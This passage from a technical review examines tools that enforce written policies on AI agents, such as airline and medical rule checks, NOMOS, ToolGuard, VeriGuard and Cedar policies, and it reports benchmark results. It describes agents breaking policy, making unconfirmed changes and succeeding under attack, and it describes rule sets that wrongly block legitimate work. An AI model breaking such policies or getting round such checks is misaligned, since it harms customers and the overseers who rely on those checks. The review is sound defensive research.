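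|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% | 14.7% | 1.7% |

When given the policy text, Auto Mode blocked fewer ordinary runs overall than Tether but missed 37 harmful runs, 35 of them in MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena it missed two of 145 harmful runs and blocked about a third as many ordinary runs as Tether, so a company with that kind of work might reasonably prefer it. But a model's verdict on the same run can vary from one occasion to the next, and nobody can prove anything about what the model will allow.

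The selection of runs probably favours Tether, because the evaluation left out the cases that need someone to read the content, where a language model should have the advantage.

Caper combines the two approaches by having a language model make the decision after it reads a short report of what the command did in the trial run. Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the safe twins. When the model received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false blocks did not. Much of Caper's advantage therefore seems to come from running the command first, which a company could do without writing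 a formal policy.

### How many rules system calls can settle

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,361 rules and sorted them by what a program would need in order to check them:

| What the check needs | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single system event | 29% | Never push to main directly |
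| The history of several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` over `let` |
| Nothing in the system shows compliance | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

So system events could settle about 45% of these rules. Many of the rules about file contents concern coding style, which existing tools can check. A bigger obstacle is that only 26% of the rules, leaving out the last row, specified every command and path that a check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite" can't be encoded until someone knows which command runs the tests.

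Zheng and colleagues responded by building ActPlane, which lets the agent work out these details and write the rules itself. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken any rule set before it started, so the worst a hijacked agent can do is leave out its own additions. Like Tether, ActPlane attaches labels to files and follows them through system events, but it works inside the core of the operating system and acts on the forbidden operation directly. It slowed test workloads by between 1.9% and 8.4%. Sistla and colleagues give no overall figure for Tether, though they say its recorder slowed their experiments significantly. With `try` alone, typical scripts suggested by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as usual. The extra time lets Tether discard all of a stopped command's changes, whereas a command that ActPlane stops halfway may leave its earlier changes behind.

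Operating systems usually refuse an action with only an error code. Zheng and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the agent which rule it broke and what to do instead. ActPlane detected about the same share of 114 recorded violations with explanations (77%) as without them (75%). But after a detected violation, agents went on to comply in 98% of cases with an explanation and 31% without one. However, of 76 runs that broke no rule, 18 went wrong with explanations and one without. Almost all of the 18 involved a rule that was too broad, and the agents presumably followed its mistaken advice.

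## An airline's rule book turned into automatic checks

Many instructions to coding agents lack the detail a program would need to check them. Customer-service policies are usually more specific. The airline policy in tau2-bench covers who can cancel a booking, what a passenger can change, and when the agent needs the customer's explicit yes. But the agent receives the policy only as text, and the airline's tools enforce very little of it. The cancellation tool confirms that a reservation exists and then marks it cancelled, even if the ticket doesn't qualify.

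### Four hand-written checks

These violations are hard to notice because they trigger no error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The agent may even have told the customer that everything went well.

Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the tools. They define a check as a function

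*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that reads the database but never changes it, and never calls a language model. Here is a simplified sketch of a check on cancellations:

```python
def check_cancellation(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return "allow"
    r = db.reservations[args["reservation_id"]]
    if r.any_flight_flown:
        return "reject: part of the trip has been flown"
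    if (r.hours_since_booking <= 24 or r.cancelled_by_airline
            or r.cabin == "business" or r.has_insurance):
        return "allow"
    return "reject: no ground for cancelling"
```

Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket three days ago and wants to cancel. None of the grounds for cancelling applies, so the function rejects the call, the database doesn't change, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection. The sketch allows some cancellations by insured customers that it should reject. Insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling, and the customer gives the reason in the conversation, which this function can't access.

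The check does protect against customers who lie about facts in the database. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. Agents handled the request correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them.

The other checks block changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that remove bags or misprice them, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session. The last check needs the session's history, so it goes slightly beyond the definition. If any of the four checks crashes, it doesn't block the request.

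The checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task and got almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something.

The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This gain is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and nobody has repeated the test. The checks rejected at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so the model probably still attempted forbidden changes, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

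Reddy and colleagues measured how often the checks were right by comparing each rejected change with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check rejected 161 changes, none of which were in the reference solution. The baggage check rejected 42, but 40 of those were in the reference solution, so it was right only 5% of the time. People had written both checks from the same policy, and the overall rise in success hid the baggage check's errors.

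Reddy and colleagues have limited evidence for crediting the cancellation check with nearly all of the gain. Dropping that check from a set of five lowered success by only two points, while dropping any one of the others raised it by three to six. They also tested the checks on the same 50 tasks they had used to write them.

Checks of this kind help only if the agent breaks rules that the tools don't enforce. The retail tools in tau2-bench already return an error for many forbidden changes, and when checks were added to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. A company that controls its own tools could put the rules inside them. The benefit also depends on the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a similar layer built from the airline policy. The layer raised a 235-billion-parameter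 model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy.

### Compiling the written policy

Hand-written checks take an engineer's time, and someone has to revise them whenever the policy changes. NOMOS, which Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe, produces them from the policy document in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary software splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from.
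2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. **Resolve.** Software looks for defects in each candidate, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It merges duplicates and drops candidates that too few of the five extractions produced.
4. **Materialize.** Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

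In the second pass, the model can only write rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds", and it must choose the condition from a fixed list. For example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

People prepare that list in advance, so the process is only partly automatic. The list has 34 conditions across the airline, retail and telecom policies. Each comes with code that evaluates it, the names of the arguments it reads, and the names of any tools that can change its outcome. With this preparation done, the third pass takes little computation, because the software only has to compare names in the rule with names in the tools' descriptions.

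The rules take facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own statements. A customer's yes covers one change, so the agent has to ask again before making another or retrying one that failed.

### A rule that blocked its own solution

The clearest defect came from the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by looking up their user ID by email address, or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks *every* tool until the customer is authenticated.

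"Every tool" includes the two customer lookups, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`, which are the only tools that can authenticate anyone. The agent would therefore have to authenticate the customer before using the tools it needs to do so. A human employee would never read the sentence that way, but a program applies it literally, so every retail conversation would get stuck at the first step.

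NOMOS repairs this with one set operation. Let *G* be the tools that a rule blocks and *E* the tools that can lift the block. The repaired rule blocks

*G*′ = *G* \ *E*

which means everything in *G* that is not in *E*. Here *E* contains the two lookups, so the agent can use them at any time, while the other tools in the rule still wait for authentication. If *G*′ is empty, NOMOS rejects the rule.

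This check is run on one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Two rules will both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without flagging a problem.

### What happened to 79 airline rules

The five extractions from the airline policy produced 79 candidates. Only 10 became rules:

| Outcome | Candidates |
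|---|---|
| Rejected because it covered all tools and NOMOS couldn't narrow it | 11 |
| Rejected because its condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 |
| Rejected because no airline tool could ever satisfy its condition | 5 |
| Rejected because too few of the five extractions produced it | 3 |
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 |
| Enforced | 10 |
| Total | 79 |

The eight rules with a missing argument include an insurance clause that the model had attached to the tool for changing flights. The five impossible rules include some that require authentication, for which the airline has no tool.

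NOMOS also repaired five candidates in the lower rows of the table. These required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. NOMOS limited the requirement to tools that change something. Including these five, 29 of the 79 candidates (37%) had a structural defect. The 42 duplicates are harmless, since the model had read the same document five times.

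A model with 26 billion parameters wrote these candidates. Yu and colleagues also tried a leading commercial model, and six of its 91 candidates had the missing-argument defect. One of its finished rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call, but NOMOS removed it while loading the rules. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, the smaller model's candidates produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could never have worked.

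Of the 10 enforced rules, one requires the customer's confirmation before any change. Two allow a cancellation only if the ticket qualifies and no part of the trip has been flown. Three limit the number of passengers and the payment methods per booking, and require the payment method to be in the customer's profile. The other four prevent the agent from removing bags, changing the number of passengers, changing the cabin after a flight has departed, or modifying a basic economy ticket.

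### Fewer violations and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues ran an agent on the 50 airline tasks five times each, with and without the compiled rules. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they counted violations with a separate set of 16 hand-written rules.

| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent made | 353 | 116 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
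| Other changes | 119 | 113 |

The agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, but the number that broke no rule barely fell (last row), so the rules do not seem to have stopped it from doing its job.

That conclusion depends on how one reads the confirmation requirement. The figures above assume that the customer must confirm each change separately. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes that the agent has announced, only 36.8% of the changes made without NOMOS, or about 130, were violations. On this reading, NOMOS reduced the number of acceptable changes by about half, from 223 to 113. Missing confirmations caused 61% of NOMOS's 226 airline refusals. They were also common in tests of LeanGuard, where Sankar and colleagues counted 338 unconfirmed changes among the calls it stopped.

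Success on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that increase could be due to chance. The rate of success on all four attempts rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which is probably a real improvement.

However, an agent can score well on the airline tasks by being cautious. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 24 of the 50 tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%. When Yu and colleagues used the same rules with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. Much of that gain must have come from tasks where the agent should refuse.

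Retail is a better test of whether the rules hinder the agent, since Kang and colleagues classify only seven of its 114 tasks as refusals. With NOMOS, the share of changes that violated the rules fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and the agent made nearly as many changes as before (582 instead of 611). Its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference within the noise.

Most of the remaining violations came from parts of the policy that NOMOS had failed to turn into rules. All three airline violations involved baggage charges, and 21 of the 40 retail violations fell under two clauses with no compiled rule. The true number of violations may be higher, because NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections, and the hand-written rules don't cover the whole policy either.

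### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all the structural checks and still forbid the wrong thing. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them.

NOMOS catches this by replaying its rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no rules. For each combination of a rule and a tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations the benchmark graded as successful. If the share reaches 90%, NOMOS flags the combination for repair.

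The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (96%) in successful telecom conversations. The same rule also covered the tool that restores a suspended phone line, but would have refused none of the 44 calls to that tool. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction, so NOMOS flags only the rule's combination with the payment tool.

The replay needs no new tests and no language model, but it needs old conversations in which the agent used the tool successfully. The confirmation rule also covers the tool that issues travel certificates, but no successful conversation had used it, so the replay couldn't test the rule there. A successful conversation can also contain a violation that the benchmark didn't detect, which is one reason the threshold can't be very low. The confirmation rule would have refused five of six bookings in successful airline conversations,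 mostly because the agent had treated one yes as enough for several changes.

A high threshold lets some real mistakes through, and the replay didn't flag one in the basic economy rule. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocks the upgrade too, because both changes go through `update_reservation_flights`.

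Yu and colleagues found the error only when they had a language model review refusals from successful conversations and checked its objections against the records. They confirmed at least four false blocks. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the independent count of violations couldn't have revealed it. That count included 234 violations without NOMOS, 10 of which were cabin changes that broke no other rule.

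### Testing generated code with examples

ToolGuard, developed at IBM Research, has a language model write ordinary Python code instead of choosing from a list of conditions. The code can express rules that nobody planned for, but it can't be checked just by comparing names, so *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses tests.

A model first matches passages of the policy to the tools they concern. For each rule, it writes examples of compliant and non-compliant requests, which an expert can review. It turns these examples into tests, then writes the code and revises it until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. In one example, a customer wants three economy seats, but the test supplies a made-up flight record with only two left, so the code should refuse the booking.

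An example in which a basic economy customer upgrades the cabin and keeps the flights would expose NOMOS's mistake, but somebody has to think of it. A model that has overlooked the exception will probably leave it out of both the code and the examples, so every test will pass. The same goes for passages that the model never assigns to a tool. GPT-4o, which did best at this step, found 77% of the relevant passages.

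Zwerdling and colleagues measured the gap with 61 tests that people had written separately. The best code passed 82% of them on average when people assigned the passages to tools, and 75% when a model did.

ToolGuard raised an agent's success rate on a single attempt from 45% to 68.5% across 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Refusals are most likely to help on these tasks, so the result gives little evidence of how ToolGuard affects legitimate requests.

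Kang and colleagues filled that gap when they used ToolGuard as a comparison for their own system. They ran all 50 airline tasks and measured how often newer agents succeeded on all four of four attempts:

| Agent | Without ToolGuard | With ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused nearly all the requests it should have refused. ToolGuard blocked legitimate changes, so the model's success rate on the 26 tasks that required a change fell from 50% to 19%. The guards in this test had no access to the conversation, although the original design allows it. This is a serious limitation because, by Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier calls.

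Companies can already try this approach. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component for its agent-building software. The component generates the code once from a written policy and reuses it on later runs.

### Proving that generated code meets a contract

Like Cedar's solver, a proof can cover every possible input. VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed at Google, has a model write a Python function for the policy along with a contract that the function must satisfy. The contract has the form

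{*P*} *f* {*Q*}

which means that if condition *P* holds before the function *f* runs, condition *Q* holds afterwards. The system first asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request, or has a model choose the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the code, and a program called Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise its work.

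For the airline, *P* might be the condition that the hours since booking are zero or more. *Q* might be the condition that the function allows a cancellation only if no flight has departed and at least one of the permitted grounds applies. Suppose the model writes 42 hours in the code instead of 24. The proof fails, because the function would allow an uninsured economy customer to cancel after 30 hours. Tests would catch the mistake only if one of them used a time between 24 and 42 hours.

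The proof doesn't show whether the contract matches the policy. If the contract bans all changes to basic economy tickets, code that refuses cabin upgrades on those tickets satisfies it, even if the policy allows them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get the contract wrong and that the user has to check it by hand.

A second weakness is that when the policy runs, a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs. A wrong booking time can therefore cause the policy to approve a forbidden cancellation, as with the wrong purchase date in the coffee machine refund. NOMOS and ToolGuard avoid this problem by reading such facts from tool results.

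Miculicich and colleagues didn't test VeriGuard on tau2-bench, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. Having a language model judge each action against the policy also reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

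It isn't clear how much the proofs contributed to this. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. The proofs also didn't prevent false blocks. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules about what particular users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 stopped every forbidden action, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it stopped.

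## How much of a medical agent's rule set can be checked

The airline policy covers a few kinds of request. An agent that works with medical records can do harm in many more ways, so its rules are a harder test of what fixed checks can cover. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, sorts the rules for such an agent into those a program could enforce and those it couldn't. It does the same for the airline policy and for an in-car voice assistant.

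The medical agent comes from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around a simulated hospital records system with 100 patients. Two physicians supplied its 300 tasks. For example, a clinician tells the agent to record a blood pressure of 118/77, to order a referral to orthopaedic surgery, or to check a patient's potassium level and order a replacement dose if it is low. Each task is a single instruction, and the clinician never confirms what the agent is about to write.

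### A policy written by a model

MedAgentBench measures ability and has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. The prompt asked for verifiable rules but didn't mention how anyone would enforce them.
2. GPT-5 carried out a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts with possible harms and works back to the rules that would prevent them. It produced 5,138 candidates. The researchers took a random 4% of these, had a model merge them into 77, and drew 20 at random. They split the 20 into 43 single requirements and removed five duplicates, which left 38.

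This produced 88 rules. Automating the main steps kept the researchers from choosing rules that suited their argument, but it meant that no doctor or hospital manager decided what belonged in the policy. An important hazard may be missing because it wasn't in the sample. Asking for verifiable rules probably also raised the share that a program can check.

Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the 88 rules as out of scope. Some concerned the surrounding system, such as a ban on storing personal information permanently, and others depended on abilities the agent's tools don't have. The results therefore cover the remaining 57, which form a plausible policy. A real hospital's policy could be easier or harder to check.

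### What fixed checks can enforce

| Agent | Rules in scope | Rules a fixed check could enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the 93 enforceable rules can be enforced just by comparing a call's arguments with another fact, such as who owns the ticket a customer wants to cancel. Three other simple methods are restricting the format of the model's output, asking the user for confirmation through fixed code, and replacing the model's message with a prepared text. These four methods cover 88 of the rules. The other five, all from the medical policy, need a record of earlier calls or of where information came from.

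That makes enforcement look easier than in the previous section, where Kang and colleagues counted 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or on earlier calls. Part of the difference may be that Hong and colleagues let the agent supply some of the missing facts. They added arguments to six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools. For instance, the original cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, but the checked version also takes a user ID and compares it with the ticket's owner. If a stranger asks to cancel the ticket and the agent fills in the owner's ID, the check passes, just as a wrong purchase date allowed the coffee machine's refund.

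The rules that resisted fall into four groups:

- Rules about manner. The medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement.
- Rules against making things up. The airline agent shouldn't give any information that didn't come from the user or the tools.
- Rules about procedure. The airline agent should collect the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Rules that need common sense. The airline agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

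A policy engine that judges only tool calls can't check the first two groups, because they concern what the agent writes to the user. The difficulty with the last group is deciding what counts as an explicit request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise argues that the meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context and that formal policy languages can't express them. Hong and colleagues suggest leaving such rules to a model judge, the subject of a later section.

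### Narrowing a vague rule

A company can sometimes replace a vague rule with a more precise one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check that rule, but it differs from the vague rule it replaces.

Suppose a customer writes, "My flight was six hours late and I want compensation." This is an explicit request, but the tool stays blocked because the reply contains more than the word "compensation." An earlier version of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* by Hong, She and colleagues, proposed a looser check that unblocks the tool once the customer mentions the word. That would help this customer, but it would also unblock the tool for someone who writes, "I don't want compensation, just get me home," and keep it blocked for someone who asks what the airline will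 pay for the delay.

Neither version stops the agent from offering compensation, which the original rule forbids. The agent could write, "Would you like compensation? Just reply with that word," and the customer's reply would satisfy both checks. The narrower rule does guarantee that nobody is paid without typing the word, which may be enough for an airline that mainly wants to prevent unrequested payouts.

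A company can also redesign the agent to make a rule enforceable. For the rule about procedure, Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking between two agents, with the second starting only after the first has the customer's details. This keeps the intended order but takes more work to build.

### Benchmarks that never state their rules

A rule has to exist in writing before anyone can narrow it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents, published from 2022 to March 2026:

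| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing about security or safety | 49 |
| Only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 2 |
| Unclear from the paper | 5 |

Hong and colleagues first planned to infer the missing rules for other benchmarks from the expected answers, but those answers sometimes conflicted. In one task from a customer-records benchmark, a user asks whether a sales lead counts as qualified "considering recent discussions", and the agent is expected to refuse because answering would breach privacy. In another task, the agent is expected to answer nearly the same question, phrased as "after assessing recent discussions", so no single rule fits both tasks.

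All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules test agents that do one kind of job, such as airline service. This makes sense because someone can list the rules in advance when the tools and tasks are few. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such agents lacked general verifiable rules. These counts cover only what researchers write down, and companies may well have clearer rules of their own. Still, a good score on most of these benchmarks is little evidence that an agent follows any particular rule.

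### Violations and task success with the checks

Hong and colleagues then tested agents with and without the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its instructions, and a language model played the user. Because the medical policy requires the user's confirmation, the researchers gave the simulated clinician the patient's details. They also created 50 medical tasks in which the user tries to talk the agent into breaking a rule.

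| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

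With the checks, violations fell to zero in every test. This follows from the design, as it did with LeanGuard. The car benchmark's own measure of rule-following, which relies partly on a model judge, also improved, from 0.83 to 0.97.

The number of violations without the checks is less certain. To test a call that lacked one of the added arguments, the researchers paused the run and asked the model to repeat the call with that argument. If the model couldn't supply it, they counted the run as a violation, even though the agent might have done nothing wrong.

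The gains in task success on the car and medical tests are statistically significant, but both airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think agents did better because they could correct a refused call, as with FORGE.

The original medical benchmark gives the agent two general tools, one for reading and one for writing. With those tools, 39% of runs had a violation and 64% succeeded. Replacing them with eight specific tools, before adding any checks, reduced violations to 23% but also lowered success to 59%. The final success rate of 67% is higher than the 64% with the general tools, but the difference could be due to chance.

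Hong and colleagues called 34 rules enforceable but enforced only 23 of them in the medical test. The benchmark already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A pharmacist could supply that information, and a hospital would probably want those checks before many of the others.

The original 300 tasks give the agent little reason to break the rules, so a check that blocked legitimate work would tend to lower the success rate. The rate rose instead, which is fairly good evidence that the 23 checks did little harm overall. An individual check could still be faulty, as the airline's baggage check was despite an overall gain.

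### The same policy translated into Cedar

Writing 23 checks by hand takes time. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used the same 88-rule policy to test a system that writes Cedar rules automatically:

1. Software builds the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the policy and the agent's instructions and writes the rules.
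3. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to look for syntax errors, unknown names, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to the model, up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.

Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so a separate program reads the conversation and passes in true-or-false values, such as whether the user has confirmed the change or whether the last tool call failed. This hides from an auditor how the program decides those values, as `refundable: true` would in the refund case.

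Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy restrictions from the server code that Hong and colleagues wrote. The published policy permits everything by default, with 39 prohibitions. Of these, 19 are labeled as coming from the written policy and 20 from the server code.

Some of the copied rules seem to reflect the benchmark more than safe practice. One rejects any order whose stated priority isn't "stat", the hospital term for "immediately". MedAgentBench grades a change by inspecting the fields the agent filled in, so such rules may explain part of the rise in medical task success if the server enforced them only when the checks were on.

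### Nearly every change refused

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from the medical test through the Cedar rules rather than running any agents. They counted a run as blocked if the rules refused any call in it. A "write" in the table is an attempt to change the records.

| Runs | Tools | All runs blocked | Runs with a write that were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
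| Ordinary | Specific | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Specific, with the hand-written checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Manipulative user | General | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Manipulative user | Specific | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Manipulative user | Specific, with the hand-written checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

With the general tools, these block rates are lower than the violation rates found by Hong and colleagues, at 30% against 39% for ordinary runs and 72% against 78% for manipulative users. Mondl and colleagues nevertheless say that the block rates are consistently higher, and take this as evidence that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy. They do not count how many of the 88 rules the Cedar policy covers.

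A bigger problem is that the rules barely distinguish ordinary work from attacks. They blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a write (98%) and all 99 of the manipulative ones. A single rule banning every write would have scored 100% in each row of the last column, but it would also have stopped the agent from recording a blood pressure.

Among the ordinary runs with specific tools, the rules also blocked 94 that only read records. That figure comes from Mondl and colleagues' own counts, which contradict their statement that a run that writes nothing can't be blocked.

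Two rules that require confirmation fired most often, 416 times each. Both test the same answer, which is true only if the agent has restated who the patient is and the user has just confirmed. Many of these refusals may be correct, since the written policy requires confirmation and the original tasks don't include it. But in the runs with hand-written checks, a tool asked the user to reply "CONFIRM", so the user had presumably confirmed many of the writes. The Cedar rules still blocked 85 of the 86 runs, so either the program that reads the conversation missed the confirmations or other rules refused the calls.

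Several other rules look too strict as written:

- The policy tells the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version refuses every call while the last tool result is an error, and it fired 346 times. An agent that corrected its request after a refusal, as Hong and colleagues had hoped, would probably trigger it. If only a successful call can clear the error, the agent is stuck, like the retail agent under the unrepaired authentication rule.
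- The policy forbids repeating a failed write unless the agent can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar version drops the exception and fired 173 times.
- The policy tells the agent to check whether the user wants a duplicate entry. The Cedar version refuses all duplicates. If a nurse measured 118/77 twice in an hour and asked the agent to record both readings in one session, the rule would refuse the second.
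- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar version refuses requests for more than 50 results. That would stop a doctor who needs 60 readings from intensive care but allow the agent to open 10 irrelevant psychiatric notes.

Two of the rules also conflict. Suppose a doctor asks for a routine orthopaedic referral. If the agent marks it "routine", the rule copied from the server refuses it because the priority isn't "stat". If the agent marks it "stat", a rule from the written policy refuses it because the doctor didn't ask for urgency. The referral can pass both rules only if the agent leaves the priority blank. Cedar's analysis would probably miss the conflict because one rule reads the priority from a typed field while the other searches for it in the request's full text. The second rule doesn't appear in the published list of refusals, so the conflict may not have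 affected the results.

Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its work. They also warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict. Without a measure of finished work, nobody can tell how much of the high block rate comes from better coverage and how much from false blocks. Replaying only successful runs, as NOMOS does, could have helped separate the two. A live agent might have asked for confirmation and succeeded on its second attempt, or the rules might have blocked that attempt too.

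### Coverage and correctness

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a paper on FORGE, distinguishes a translated policy's coverage (every relevant requirement has a rule) from its faithfulness (the requirement behind each rule justifies it). The Cedar rule on failed writes counts towards coverage, but it isn't faithful, because it blocks retries that the written policy allows. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly warns that a deterministic engine with a missing exception will make the same wrong decisions every time.

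A correct policy has to agree with the organisation's intent on every call. Let *W* be the set of calls the hospital wants to allow and *P* the set the policy allows. There are then two kinds of error:

- *P* \ *W*, the calls that the policy allows but shouldn't.
- *W* \ *P*, the false blocks.

Removing calls from *P* can only raise the block rate, whether or not those calls belong in *W*.

Counting the rules a policy gets right can also be misleading, because one wrong rule can block a whole class of legitimate requests. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's Cedar policies passed 69% of the individual checks, but only 34% of the policies passed all of their checks.

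AutoCedar, the system that has a reviewer approve each requirement before a model writes the policy, tests for both kinds of error. Vatsa and colleagues call the set of calls that the policy must allow the floor, *F*, and the largest set it may allow the ceiling, *C*. The solver then checks that

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*

If a hospital put a confirmed routine referral in the floor, for example, the solver would reject any policy that refused it.

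Vatsa and colleagues had a model write policies from the requirements for iTrust, a medical records system, and tested them on 208 requests with known correct decisions. When the model wrote the policy directly, the policy had the vocabulary to express 189 of the requests but decided only 51 of those correctly. With AutoCedar, the model's policy could express 181 and decided 179 of those correctly.

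## Permissions written afresh for each task

An agent's needs depend on the task somebody has given it, so a fixed limit, such as the 50 results in the Cedar version of the medical policy, can't suit every task.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that this problem gets worse as agents take on more kinds of work. Deleting an email may be right if the user asked the agent to clear out junk, but wrong if the user asked for a summary. A standing rule treats both cases the same, so it blocks too much in some situations and too little in others. Asking the user every time doesn't work well either, because people tire of the questions and approve too much.

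Ideally, a security expert would write a new policy for every request. Since that is impractical, Tsai and Bagdasarian have a language model write the policy and a fixed program enforce it. The policy should allow only what the task needs.

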